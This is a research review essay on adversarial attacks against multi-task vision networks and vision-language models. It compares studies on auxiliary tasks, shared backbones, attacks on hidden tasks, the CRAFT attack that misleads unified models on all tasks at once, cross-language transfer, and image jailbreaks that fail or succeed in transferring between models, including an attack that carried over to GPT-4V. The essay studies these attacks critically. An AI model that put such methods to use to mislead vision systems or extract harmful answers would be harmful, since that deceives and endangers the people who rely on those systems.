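Task weights can mislead an all-task attack more directly. Suppose two tasks have gradients of equal length, but the joint loss weights one by 1 and the other by 0.01. An attack on that loss will follow the first task almost entirely, and the second will look safe because the attack did little to change it. This can't explain the fall from 0.86 to 0.52 for segmentation, where the attacker targeted one task. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so multiplying a single loss by 0.01 leaves the attack unchanged. The tuned weights must have changed the network during training in a way that made its gradients less useful to PGD, though the experiments don't show exactly how.

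Ghamizi and colleagues' comparisons of norms, budgets and encoders may be less reliable than they appear, because their standard attack, PGD, evidently missed most of the possible damage to depth. On the z-depth specialist, which has no task weights to tune, vulnerability was 5.61 under PGD but 23.88 under APGD. By contrast, Croce and Hein had found the two attacks almost equally strong on classifiers when PGD was well tuned.

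With equal weights, 9 of the 20 pairs were less vulnerable than the specialist under APGD, close to the 11 under PGD, but individual results changed more than the total. For edges, adding any second task reduced vulnerability under PGD but increased it under APGD, where the specialist scored 81.77 and the pairs scored between 135.4 and 171.8. Some of this is probably noise, since the edge specialist scored 81.77 in the equal-weight results and 68.06 in the tuned ones, even though it has only one loss and tuning weights shouldn't affect it.

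Ghamizi and colleagues reject weighting and conclude that adding less vulnerable tasks is the only viable way to make these networks more robust. They argue that for every specialist, at least one two-task network did better under the adaptive attacks. Under APGD, this is true for four of the five tasks, though segmentation improved by only 0.01. The exception is edges, which no second task helped.

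### Choosing auxiliary tasks

Training and attacking a network for every possible combination of tasks is expensive, so Ghamizi and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to predict which combinations would be robust. They tried three predictors and measured how closely each tracked relative vulnerability:

- The network's performance on clean images had a correlation of 0.98 with its robustness.
- The vulnerability of the same combination on the smaller ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.94 with its vulnerability on ResNet-50.
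- Vulnerability after 50 rounds of training had a correlation of 0.55 with vulnerability after the full 150.

The two high correlations may not show that an engineer could choose partner tasks by testing combinations on a small network, or without running attacks at all. The significance levels reported with them fit a sample of about 25 combinations, the number of entries in the five-by-five table above, which suggests that Ghamizi and colleagues pooled all the main tasks. Pooling would inflate the correlations, because vulnerability differs far more between main tasks (from about 0.9 for segmentation to about 18 for edges) than between partners for the same task. In that table, a predictor based only on the main task would reach a correlation of 0.96, but it would give every partner the same score and so be useless for choosing one.

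Clean performance is also a problematic predictor of relative vulnerability because the clean error is its denominator, so the two are linked by construction. A convincing test would calculate the correlations separately for each main task.

Other experiments suggest that there is no fixed ranking of good partner tasks. In *UniNet*, Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz (2021) attacked a multi-task network trained on Cityscapes to study how its tasks affect one another. Semantic tasks, which identify what things are, interacted strongly with one another, as did geometric tasks, which recover shape and distance. The influence between the two groups was asymmetric. The figures from Ghamizi and colleagues show a similar asymmetry: segmentation reduced the vulnerability of surface normals from 10.82 to 7.43, while surface normals raised segmentation's from 0.82 to 0.96.

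The best task to train alongside segmentation can also change with the training method. In ordinary training on Cityscapes, Mao and colleagues found that image reconstruction protected segmentation slightly better than depth did. They then repeated the comparison with adversarial training and the Houdini attack, which directly targets the segmentation score. The model trained only on segmentation scored 17.05 mIoU. Adding reconstruction raised the score only to 17.36, while adding depth raised it to 19.45.

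A later project led by Ghamizi combined auxiliary tasks with adversarial training. *GAT* reports 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, better than eight other adversarial training methods. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the method raised robust AUC from 50% to 83%. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing.) These gains are much larger than any from auxiliary tasks alone, but they come from the whole training method, so they don't show how much the choice of task contributed. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it is still an open question which combination of tasks is least vulnerable.

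### How far the settings explain the disagreement

The norm explains less than it first appears to. Mao and colleagues found their gains under ℓ∞ attacks, and Ghamizi and colleagues used the same numerical budget, 8/255, for both norms, which made their ℓ2 attack extremely weak. The apparent effect of the norm could be an effect of attack strength, which would fit the theorem, since it is most accurate for tiny changes.

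Attack budget more plausibly explains the disagreement. Mao and colleagues attacked their two-task networks at 4/255, and Ghamizi and colleagues report unreliable protection only above that level, so both could be right about single-task attacks. But Mao and colleagues also tested all-task attacks at budgets up to 16/255 and still found gains. Those attacks used only 10 steps at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255, so a stronger attack might have reduced the gains.

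Mao and colleagues ran their single-task attacks only on small networks, with ResNet-18 on Taskonomy and a 22-layer network on Cityscapes, so the 80% figure for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 doesn't contradict their result. It does suggest that the benefit of extra tasks doesn't carry over to larger encoders. The reason may be that extra tasks protect a network by forcing it to compress its features, as in Daras and colleagues' linear example, and a larger encoder has less need to compress. Ghamizi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

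Weights may matter as much as any of these. Mao and colleagues gave their auxiliary tasks small weights chosen for robustness, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues' standard networks used equal weights. When Ghamizi and colleagues tuned the weights, every pair looked better than its specialist under PGD, but only 8 of the 20 pairs kept that advantage under APGD. Mao and colleagues' gains could also be partly due to weak attacks. As evidence against this, their gains on Cityscapes survived 100 steps of PGD, and under 100 steps of Houdini the network that had also learned reconstruction scored 6.24, compared with 5.04 for the specialist. But these attacks used a fixed step size, so an attack that adapts its steps might still remove the advantage.

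The two groups also measured success differently, which can lead to opposite conclusions about segmentation. Mao and colleagues compared performance under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues compared the proportional rise in error. In Mao and colleagues' results, the segmentation specialist fell from 43.19 to 13.36 mIoU under attack, so its error rose by 53%. A network that also learned surface normals fell from 46.35 to 16.63. It scored higher both before and after the attack, but its error rose by 55%. All ten partner tasks improved segmentation under attack, but nine of them made it more vulnerable by the relative measure. This calculation uses average scores, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues averaged over individual images. An engineer who cares about a car's segmentation accuracy under attack should prefer the network that also learned surface normals.

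For most other tasks, the choice of measure changes little. When all 110 pairs from Mao and colleagues are rescored by relative error, about 80 outperform the specialist, compared with 90 by their own count. For the 20 pairs that also appear in the table from Ghamizi and colleagues, the number falls from 16 to 14, which is still more than the 11 that Ghamizi and colleagues found.

Why particular pairs help remains unexplained. When scored by the same relative measure, the two sets of results agree on whether the partner helped in 13 of those 20 pairs, and about 10 would agree by chance. For example, adding segmentation as a partner cut the error of z-depth under attack by 59% in one study but left it slightly more vulnerable in the other. The studies used different budgets, weights and numbers of attack steps, and neither reports repeated training runs for these pairs, so some of the mismatch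 may be chance. If the choice of tasks decides how robust a network is, the right choice should be much more consistent from one study to the next.

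## The view that shared parameters spread failures

Ghamizi and colleagues asked which tasks a network should learn together, while other researchers ask how much of the network those tasks should share. Their concern about faults in shared weights applies to the layers within a network and, on a larger scale, to the many applications companies build on the same model.

### Inherited defects

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, made the larger-scale argument. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their argument has three premises:

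- Many applications rest on a few models. By 2021, almost all leading language-processing systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT and RoBERTa.
- Adapted models keep the original's defects, especially if developers change it little.
- The defects are hard to find in advance, because a foundation model's abilities emerge from training and its developers can't foresee every use.

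One defect in a shared model can therefore appear in many applications at once. The worst case is a system whose safeguards depend on the same model as the function they guard, since one weakness could then disable both.

A defect can come from a skill the application never uses. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, once classified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck the word "iPod" on it. Bommasani and colleagues infer that a face recognition system built on CLIP's features would still respond to text, so a person might evade it by wearing printed words.

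By the same reasoning, applications can also inherit a foundation model's strengths, and its developer can afford to spend more on security than the developer of any single application could. The argument therefore implies that failures will coincide, but does not show whether there will be more of them.

The second premise also may not hold. Even when every task receives the same faulty features, a task head can ignore the ones its task doesn't need, and further training can remove some of them. How much of a defect survives therefore has to be measured.

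### Whether shared models fail the same people

Some of the same researchers soon tested the argument on ordinary errors. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measured how often every model in a group fails the same person, and divided that by the rate expected if the models failed independently. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people independently, both will fail the same person 1% of the time. If the observed rate is 3%, the ratio is 3.

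Researchers first trained simple models on census and credit records. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different samples from the same population. Each model's error rate was nearly the same either way, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

More surprisingly, pairs of models that shared a foundation model, CLIP, had fewer coincident failures than pairs trained from random weights. The researchers used a collection of celebrity portraits to train one model in each pair to detect earrings and the other to detect necklaces. Some pairs used a simple classifier on top of CLIP's frozen features (linear probing), some started from CLIP and continued training all its weights (fine-tuning), and the rest started from random weights. The pairs trained from random weights had the most coincident failures,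 followed by linear probing and then fine-tuning. The inherited-defects argument predicts the most for linear probing and the fewest for the pairs that never used CLIP.

The researchers suggest that the models trained only on the portraits learned that collection's quirks, while CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so. If so, the training data mattered more than whether the models shared weights.

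Their language experiments, based on RoBERTa, came closer to the prediction. Linear probing again produced more coincident failures than fine-tuning. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged did about as well as fine-tuning, which changes all of them. The researchers concluded that the number of shared parameters is probably the wrong measure of sharing. (The language datasets had no individuals in common, so this comparison used failure rates for men and women as groups.)

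These results weaken the claim that a shared model always makes errors coincide. They are less informative about attacks, because an attacker searches for the most damaging change, however rarely it would occur by chance.

### How to attack every task at once

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether sharing weights between tasks spreads an attack. They divided the backbone, the part of a network below the task heads, into five blocks. At each block, tasks could share one copy or have their own. On NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, they trained 25 networks to do segmentation, depth estimation and surface normal estimation. The designs ranged from a separate network for each task to one network whose tasks shared all five blocks. They trained another 15 on Tiny-Taskonomy, which adds keypoints and edges.

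The researchers needed an attack that could damage all the tasks, but segmentation dominated the attack on the summed losses. Suppose that brightening one pixel would raise the segmentation loss at a rate of 9, but lower the depth loss at a rate of 1 and the surface-normal loss at a rate of 2. The sum is +6, so the attack brightens the pixel, which hurts segmentation and slightly improves the other two predictions. Attacks under an ℓ∞ budget use only the sign of the sum, so the task with the largest gradients determines the direction for most pixels.

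Zhang and colleagues instead maximised the average proportional rise in loss:

average over tasks of (Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x)) / Lᵢ(x),

where Lᵢ is the loss on task i, x is the image and δ is the change to it. For a small change, each term is approximately δ · ∇Lᵢ / Lᵢ, where ∇Lᵢ is the task's input gradient. The best move at each pixel is therefore a full step in the direction given by the sign of

∇L₁/L₁ + ∇L₂/L₂ + … + ∇L_M/L_M.

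If the current losses in the example are 3 for segmentation, 0.2 for depth and 0.4 for surface normals, the three rates become 3, −5 and −5. Their sum is −7, so the attack darkens the pixel. Units no longer matter, because multiplying a task's loss by 100 also multiplies its gradient by 100, so their ratio stays the same. The attack recalculates the weights at every step, so a task whose loss has risen counts for less at the next step.

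Zhang and colleagues scored each attack by the average percentage by which it worsened the tasks' results. The score can exceed 100 because an error can more than double. With APGD and a budget of ε = 8 (apparently on a scale of 0 to 255), the summed attack scored 67.42 on the fully shared NYUv2 network, the balanced attack scored 108.57, and an attack on depth alone scored 133.54. Depth errors can grow so much that attacking depth alone can raise the average more than the balanced attack does, so the balanced attack is better at harming every task than at maximising total damage.

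### How sharing changes the spread of an attack

To measure how far an attack on one task reaches the others, Zhang and colleagues defined a transfer ratio. For an attack on task x in a network with n tasks, it is

(1/(n − 1)) × the sum over the other tasks y of (damage to y / damage to x).

For example, if an attack on segmentation makes segmentation 80% worse, surface normals 40% worse and depth 32% worse, the ratio is (40/80 + 32/80)/2 = 0.45. A ratio of 0 means the attack did not harm the other tasks.

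The ratios for six NYUv2 networks under APGD were:

| Blocks shared | Segmentation attacked | Surface normals attacked | Depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The ratio rose 23-fold for segmentation and tripled for surface normals. For depth, it rose from 0.08 to 0.15 according to the paper's text, but the table lists the starting value as 0.10. Sharing is not the only cause of transfer, since an attack on the surface-normal specialist carried over at a ratio of 0.17 to the other specialists, which shared no weights with it.

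The low ratio for depth is misleading. If both sets of results used the same budget, we can combine the ratios with the average damage from each attack to calculate how much the attack harmed the targeted task and how much it harmed the other two.

| Task attacked | Damage to it, no sharing | Damage to it, full sharing | Average damage to the other two, no sharing | Average damage to the other two, full sharing |
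|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 89% | 88% | 2% | 41% |
| Surface normals | 53% | 101% | 9% | 54% |
| Depth | 189% | 308% | 19% | 46% |

In the fully shared network, all three attacks worsened performance on the other tasks by between 41% and 54%. The attack on depth harmed the other tasks about as much as the other two attacks did, but its ratio was low because performance on depth itself fell so much.

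The results also bear on the cancellation theorem of Mao and colleagues, under which training on several tasks gives less protection when the tasks' gradients point the same way. For a very small ℓ2 attack on task x, the damage to task y divided by the damage to x equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients, multiplied by the ratio of y's sensitivity to x's. Full sharing changed each task's sensitivity by less than a factor of two, judging by the damage when that task was the target. That is far too little to explain a rise from 0.02 to 0.46, so the gradients must have become much better aligned. The estimate is rough because these attacks were neither very small nor bounded in ℓ2, but it supports the suspicion that a shared encoder removes some of the protection that several tasks would otherwise provide.

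### Whether the shared network is weaker overall

A network with a higher transfer ratio isn't necessarily more vulnerable. Suppose an attack makes its target task 100% worse and a second task 10% worse, and that sharing parameters changes those figures to 40% and 20%. The transfer ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but the total damage almost halves. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that more sharing comes with greater vulnerability, citing the rise from 87.58 to 108.57 under the balanced attack on NYUv2. Their results on the other dataset go the opposite way. The table gives the average damage across all tasks under APGD.

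| Attack | NYUv2, no sharing | NYUv2, full sharing | Tiny-Taskonomy, no sharing | Tiny-Taskonomy, full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 30.74 | 56.39 | 245.25 | 227.99 |
| Surface normals only | 23.52 | 69.60 | 23.21 | 76.06 |
| Depth only | 75.62 | 133.54 | 117.83 | 103.84 |
| Keypoints only | – | – | 12.40 | 15.97 |
| Edges only | – | – | 11.37 | 21.87 |
| Summed losses | 58.30 | 67.42 | 279.28 | 226.97 |
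| Balanced | 87.58 | 108.57 | 270.25 | 192.85 |

On NYUv2, the balanced attack did more damage to all 24 networks with any sharing than to the separate specialists. On Tiny-Taskonomy, it did less damage to all 14 networks with any sharing than to the specialists. The choice of attack doesn't explain this difference, because under the most damaging attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on each network, full sharing still raises the damage by about 51% on NYUv2 and lowers it by about 18% on Tiny-Taskonomy.

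The scoring may explain part of it, because Zhang and colleagues measured each Tiny-Taskonomy task by its loss, and the segmentation loss can grow without limit. Attacking segmentation alone made the five specialists 245% worse on average. If the other four tasks barely changed, the segmentation loss must have grown to about 13 times its original value. The average therefore depends mostly on segmentation, and can fall even if several other tasks become easier to damage. Attacks on surface normals, keypoints and edges all did more damage on average in the fully shared network, and the damage from attacking surface normals more than tripled.

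The number of parameters complicates the comparison on both datasets. The fully shared network has 21 million, compared with a combined 64 million for the three NYUv2 specialists and 106 million for the five on Tiny-Taskonomy. Each task passes through a backbone of the same size in either case, but in the shared network the tasks split its capacity, and Mądry and colleagues found that robustness requires extra capacity. To separate the effect of sharing from that of capacity, researchers would need to widen the shared backbone until the parameter totals matched.

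Size can't be the whole cause. In three of the NYUv2 networks, two tasks shared the first two blocks and the third task had its own backbone. Early blocks are small, so these networks had 63.6 million parameters, only 0.4% fewer than the specialists. The balanced attack scored 93.73, 108.60 and 118.63 on them, 7% to 35% more than on the specialists. The three networks differ only in which two tasks share the blocks, so the choice of partner apparently matters here too, as Ghamizi and colleagues would expect.

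Damage also did not rise steadily with sharing. It peaked at 130.93 in a network with 62.5 million parameters, where all the tasks shared the first block, two tasks shared the next two blocks, and none shared the rest. Fourteen of the 23 partly shared networks did worse than the fully shared one. Choosing partial sharing as a compromise could therefore make a network more vulnerable than either full sharing or no sharing would.

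Measuring damage as a percentage of the error on unaltered inputs may also exaggerate the harm from sharing, because sharing weights often lowers that error. The evidence that attacks spread further in a shared network is therefore much stronger than the evidence that sharing makes a network weaker overall. Spread still matters, because a car can't use depth estimates to catch segmentation errors if one altered image spoils both.

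### Attacks on a hidden task

Sharing parameters can also expose a task to attack even when the attacker can't observe it. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike et al., 2024) gives the example of a face recognition system at a building's entrance that also secretly estimates each visitor's age and gender. The attacker, who might simply want privacy, has no outputs or labelled examples from the hidden task, but does have the shared backbone's weights and some access to the visible tasks.

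This is realistic because many developers train only the heads on top of a public backbone, which an attacker could also download.

The attack exploits catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose an old skill when it trains only on others. Zhe and colleagues further trained a copy of the network on the visible tasks alone, so that its backbone lost features that only the hidden task needed. They then searched for a small change to the image that would make the original backbone produce the copy's features. A penalty kept those features useful for the visible tasks. On datasets of faces and clothing, the attack degraded the hidden task at least 20% more than existing attacks that work without access to the target model, and had only a limited effect on the visible tasks.

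The result partly supports the view that sharing spreads failure, because an attacker with access to the shared weights can damage a task they have never observed. But it also shows that tasks with the same backbone don't have to fail together, since the attack harmed one and largely spared the others. The attack should work best when the hidden task relies on features that the visible tasks don't need, because forgetting would be less likely to remove features that both use.

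An attacker may also be able to find out whether a network was trained on a particular task. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes tests, on images and language, that infer this from the features the network returns. The attacker needs samples from the suspected task, but only query access to the shared part of the network. In the paper's theory, an attacker with samples from the actual training data has an advantage over one with new samples of the same kind.

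### Common backbones and separate weights

More recent experiments have mostly attacked backbones that many applications already share, without varying the amount of sharing. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, altered images to disrupt a backbone's features as much as possible, without using any task's loss, and measured the effect on several tasks. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, targeted the internal structure of CLIP and similar networks. Their attack impaired classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. *VEAttack* (2025) extends the approach to vision-language models by attacking only their image encoder.

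These experiments confirm that features used by many tasks are a useful target for attackers. They don't show how much damage the same attacker could have done to separate specialist models, so they don't establish whether sharing parameters increases the total harm.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) is a larger study that came closer to a controlled comparison. It considers attackers who know which public backbone a classifier started from but may not know how its owner trained it further. The researchers trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of backbones, using four fine-tuning methods and four datasets, according to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the same experiment. They attacked each classifier with adversarial images made using other classifiers with the same backbone. This design isolates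 how much an attacker gains from knowing the training details, but not the effect of sharing, because the attacker's models always share the target's backbone.

Separate networks, the usual alternative to sharing, can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues built adversarial images against the fully shared NYUv2 network and tested them on the separate specialists. The balanced attack scored 84.44 on the original network, 25.32 on the specialists, and between 27.46 and 43.78 on six partly shared networks. (The text gives the budget as 8, but the 84.44 matches the results for a budget of 4.) *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) had already reported that images built against one multi-task network on NYUv2 greatly reduced the performance of another with a different design.

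Current language models also share weaknesses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely used model can reach every application that depends on it, and that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some language models wrote code and others reviewed it, which reduced security flaws by up to 50% overall. But some kinds of flaw repeatedly got past the reviewers, and several of these, such as unsafe web redirects, recurred across different models. A developer who replaces one generalist with several separate models should therefore test whether they fail on the same inputs.

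## Whether one altered image misleads a unified model on every task

A unified vision-language model does many image-and-text tasks without separate heads, unlike the networks in the sharing experiments. An instruction, such as "describe this image" or "find the dog", selects the task. Someone who alters a photograph usually can't predict which instruction will accompany it, so the most useful attack would mislead the model under any instruction.

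### Why the tasks depend on the same features

In the usual design, an image encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into features. A language model then takes the features and the instruction and generates an answer, which may be a sentence, a label or the coordinates of a bounding box.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa. The model needs the features of the patches covering the cat for five tasks: writing a caption, listing and boxing every object (detection), naming whatever is inside a given box (region naming), finding the box that fits a given name (localisation), and answering the question "What animal is on the sofa?" If an attacker makes those features resemble those of a dog, all five answers could change together.

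An altered image doesn't necessarily mislead a unified model on every task, because the image's features contain far more than a label and each instruction may lead the language model to use a different part of them. A change that turns "cat" into "dog" in the caption might not change the label in object detection. Testing this requires giving the model the same altered image with every instruction.

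### Success on each task and on all of them

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, built a benchmark of 3,000 photographs to test this. In each photograph, the attacker must make the model mistake one object for another specified object, such as a cat for a dog or a bicycle for a motorcycle. The benchmark covers captioning, detection, region naming and localisation, but not question answering. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 16/255 (an ℓ∞ limit), four times the limit Mao and colleagues used in their single-task attacks.

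The researchers attacked three open models, OFA, UnifiedIO-2 and Florence-2, with full access to their weights. Their attack, CRAFT, moves the features of the object's patches towards the model's representation of the target's name and away from those of other names, without using the tasks' losses.

A caption counts as a success for the attacker only if it names the target and omits the original object. In detection, the target's label must appear on a box that closely matches the original object's box. The table shows CRAFT's success rates in per cent. The "if independent" column is the product of the four single-task rates, which is the share of images that would fool the model on all four tasks if success on each task were independent of success on the others.

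| Model | Captioning | Detection | Region naming | Localisation | All four, if independent | All four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 39.4 | 31.9 | 43.5 | 42.6 | 2.3 | 28.6 |
| UnifiedIO-2 | 66.2 | 53.1 | 68.6 | 52.5 | 12.7 | 48.5 |
| Florence-2 | 76.5 | 56.5 | 84.9 | 64.9 | 23.8 | 47.1 |

Single-task success rates only loosely constrain the joint success rate. Florence-2's single-task rates, for example, are compatible with any joint rate from 0 to 56.5%. The measured joint rate was 47.1%, about twice what it would be if success on each task were independent. Across the three models, between 83% and 92% of the images that fooled the model on the hardest task fooled it on all four.

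Some of this overlap may have a cause other than shared features. Zhao and colleagues found that swaps between similar objects generally succeeded more often than swaps between dissimilar ones. It may be easy to make any network identify a photographed cat as a dog, in which case four separate networks would also tend to fail on the same images.

The reported results for UnifiedIO-2 also contain a small inconsistency. If 65.2% of images fooled at least three tasks and 48.5% fooled all four, then each image fooled at least 2.44 tasks on average, but the single-task success rates add up to only 2.40.

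For comparison, the researchers also built attacks on Florence-2 that each targeted one task, and measured their effect on the other three (again in per cent).

| Attack built on | Captioning | Detection | Region naming | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 93.5 | 24.1 | 34.6 | 29.6 | 21.3 |
| Detection | 45.1 | 82.7 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 31.6 |
| Region naming | 52.3 | 54.8 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 42.0 |
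| Localisation | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.7 | 73.6 | 15.3 |
| Object features (CRAFT) | 76.5 | 56.5 | 84.9 | 64.9 | 47.1 |

The number of tasks an attack affects evidently depends on which task the attacker targets. The captioning attack succeeded on captioning for almost every image, but on all four tasks for only about a fifth. The region-naming attack succeeded on all four nearly as often as CRAFT did, and it succeeded slightly more often on localisation than on region naming. Region naming depends almost entirely on the identity of one object, which the other tasks also need, whereas a caption can probably change for many reasons that don't affect a detected label.

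Another comparison supports this explanation. When CRAFT changed features across the whole image instead of only in the object's patches, its all-four rate fell from 47.1% to 15.0%. The tasks therefore seem to share the object's own features rather than a general impression of the scene.

These rates may underestimate the problem. CRAFT fooled region naming more often than the attack built on that task did, so the single-task attacks were not as strong as they could have been. The benchmark also counts only changes to the specified target. Zhao and colleagues note that most failed swaps between dissimilar objects still destroyed the original content, so the model may have given wrong answers that the benchmark did not count.

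### What a wider search adds

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (August 2026) tried to improve on CRAFT by searching over both changes to the image and numerical representations close to the original object's name. The attack moves the image away from these representations. In both searches, the method keeps several candidates and repeatedly selects, varies and combines the best. The user's wording stays the same.

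The text-side and image-side searches each helped, but using both was barely better than using the text-side search alone. On Florence-2, a standard attack confined to the object fooled the model on all four tasks for 31.1% of images. Adding the text-side search alone raised this to 44.0%, adding the image-side search alone raised it to 41.4%, and adding both raised it to 44.3%.

The claimed improvement over CRAFT is also doubtful. Lin and colleagues used a budget of 32/255, but their rerun of CRAFT reached only 35.5% on Florence-2, while Zhao and colleagues had reported 47.1% with half that budget. Compared with the originally published CRAFT results, the new method does better on UnifiedIO-2 (51.0% against 48.5%) but worse on Florence-2 and OFA. One table lists 62.3% as the new method's rate on all four tasks, but the main results list that figure as its rate on at least three.

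The more useful result is how success varied with the budget. These are the rates for the full method on Florence-2, in per cent:

| Budget | Captioning | Detection | Region naming | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 63.6 | 0.8 |
| 8/255 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 44.0 | 70.5 | 26.3 |
| 16/255 | 63.0 | 56.9 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 44.1 |
| 32/255 | 70.7 | 61.1 | 84.6 | 62.8 | 44.3 |
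| 64/255 | 73.3 | 60.1 | 88.6 | 58.5 | 41.7 |

At 4/255, the attack fooled localisation on most images but had almost no effect on the other three tasks. This may be because the localisation instruction names the target, so the model only has to decide where the "dog" is, whereas in the other tasks the attack succeeds only if the model produces the wrong name itself. The model's resistance to a small attack on captions therefore doesn't show that its localisation is safe.

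Above a perturbation size of 16/255, the share of images that fooled the model on all four tasks stopped rising, because the attack succeeded less often on localisation as it succeeded more often on captioning and region naming. Even at 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range, fewer than half the images fooled the model on all four tasks. A different attack might succeed more often.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test question answering, reading text in images, or closed commercial models. It is reasonable to expect that a wrong object representation would also corrupt answers to questions, but neither study tested this.

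### Images altered in one language

Changing the language of an instruction also changes what the model must produce from the same image. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked two open models, PALO (ten languages) and PARROT (six languages). They altered each image to spoil its caption in one language, using 100 steps of APGD with a budget of 8/255, then asked for captions in every language the model handled.

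Images altered by an attack built in one language also produced worse captions in the other languages, for both short captions and long descriptions. Even attacks built in Bengali, a language with relatively little training data, damaged English and French captions. Attacks built in English damaged English captions the most. Attacks built in Chinese also damaged them considerably, while those built in languages with less training data did less damage.

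Malik and colleagues conclude that the languages share a vulnerable representation of images and text, but the image encoder could also explain the result, and more simply. Both models use a CLIP image encoder, which processes the picture before the language model writes anything. If the attack ruins the encoder's features, captions will get worse in every language, even if the language model represents each language separately. A targeted attack that makes the models call a cat a dog in both English and Bengali would be a stronger test of shared meaning.

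The researchers also claim that images built to draw out harmful answers transfer across languages, but they tested each image only in the language used to build it, so that experiment can't show transfer. They didn't run gradient attacks on Qwen3-VL, a newer model with more thorough multilingual training, or on closed systems.

### Why the same image may fail on another model

An attack that spreads across tasks and languages within one model may have no effect on another model. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. They optimised images to make a model answer harmful requests rather than misname an object. The images always worked on the models they were optimised on, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model.

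An image built against eight models at once also failed on every model outside the group, though it worked on all eight after about as many steps as an attack on one model needed. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the attacker so much freedom that the search can easily find one that exploits the peculiarities of all eight models without finding any weakness they share with a ninth. A text attack of 20 tokens has roughly 10^100 possible forms, whereas an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^2,000,000.

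Transfer did occur between very similar models, which had started training from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data. An image built on one model raised a score for harmful and useful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. Further training on the same data gradually weakened the effect. Attacking eight models very similar to a target model together usually brought the target's score close to its maximum.

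*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how networks arrange their features. Suppose a network turns an input x into features φ(x) and answers with w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network whose features and weights are both rotated in the same way gives exactly the same answers, so any change to x changes both networks' answers equally.

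Adding the same change δ directly to the features of each network moves the first network's answer by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, where Q is the rotation between the two sets of features. If Q is random and δ is the best attack on the first network, the second network's answer moves in the opposite direction half the time. Its shift is typically about 1/√H as large as the first's, where H is the number of features, or about 1.6% with 4,096 features.

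An altered photograph may not transfer between vision-language models, even though it is an input and this argument seems to imply that it should. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that many of these models use a small trained adapter to convert image features into something the language model can read. To the language model, the result is more like a change to its internal features than like ordinary text. They found that these converted features differed greatly between models. When they optimised changes to the converted features directly, bypassing the encoder and adapter, the attack did transfer between language models. Text attacks also transferred, with success rates on new models ranging from 0 to 100%.

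The same algebra explains how an attack can spread within a model. Two tasks in one model may have different weights, w₁ and w₂, but they use the same features, so there is no rotation between them. A change δ affects the second task by w₂·δ, which is large whenever the two tasks rely on similar features. An attack therefore spreads across tasks only if they use the features in similar ways, while spreading across models also requires the models to arrange their features similarly.

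This account is incomplete, because Gupta and colleagues tested only models with adapters, and real networks differ by more than a rotation. Lin and colleagues' description leaves it unclear whether their results are a counterexample. They describe generating images on Florence-2 and evaluating transfer to OFA and UnifiedIO-2, but a transferred attack would be unlikely to succeed more often on UnifiedIO-2 (51.0%) than on Florence-2 (44.3%), so they may have attacked each model separately.

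### What this means for closed systems

Attacks on a closed commercial system must be black-box, because the owner keeps the weights private. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that this secrecy offers real protection against images designed to draw out harmful answers, at least those made with the gradient attacks they tried. It offers much less if the company built its system by lightly retraining an open model, because an attacker could then obtain closely related models.

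Secrecy appears to be a weaker defence against images that make a system misidentify their contents. Zhao and colleagues used Florence-2 to alter a few cat photographs, and GPT-4V, an early commercial vision-language model from OpenAI, identified the cats as dogs. They published examples but no success rate.

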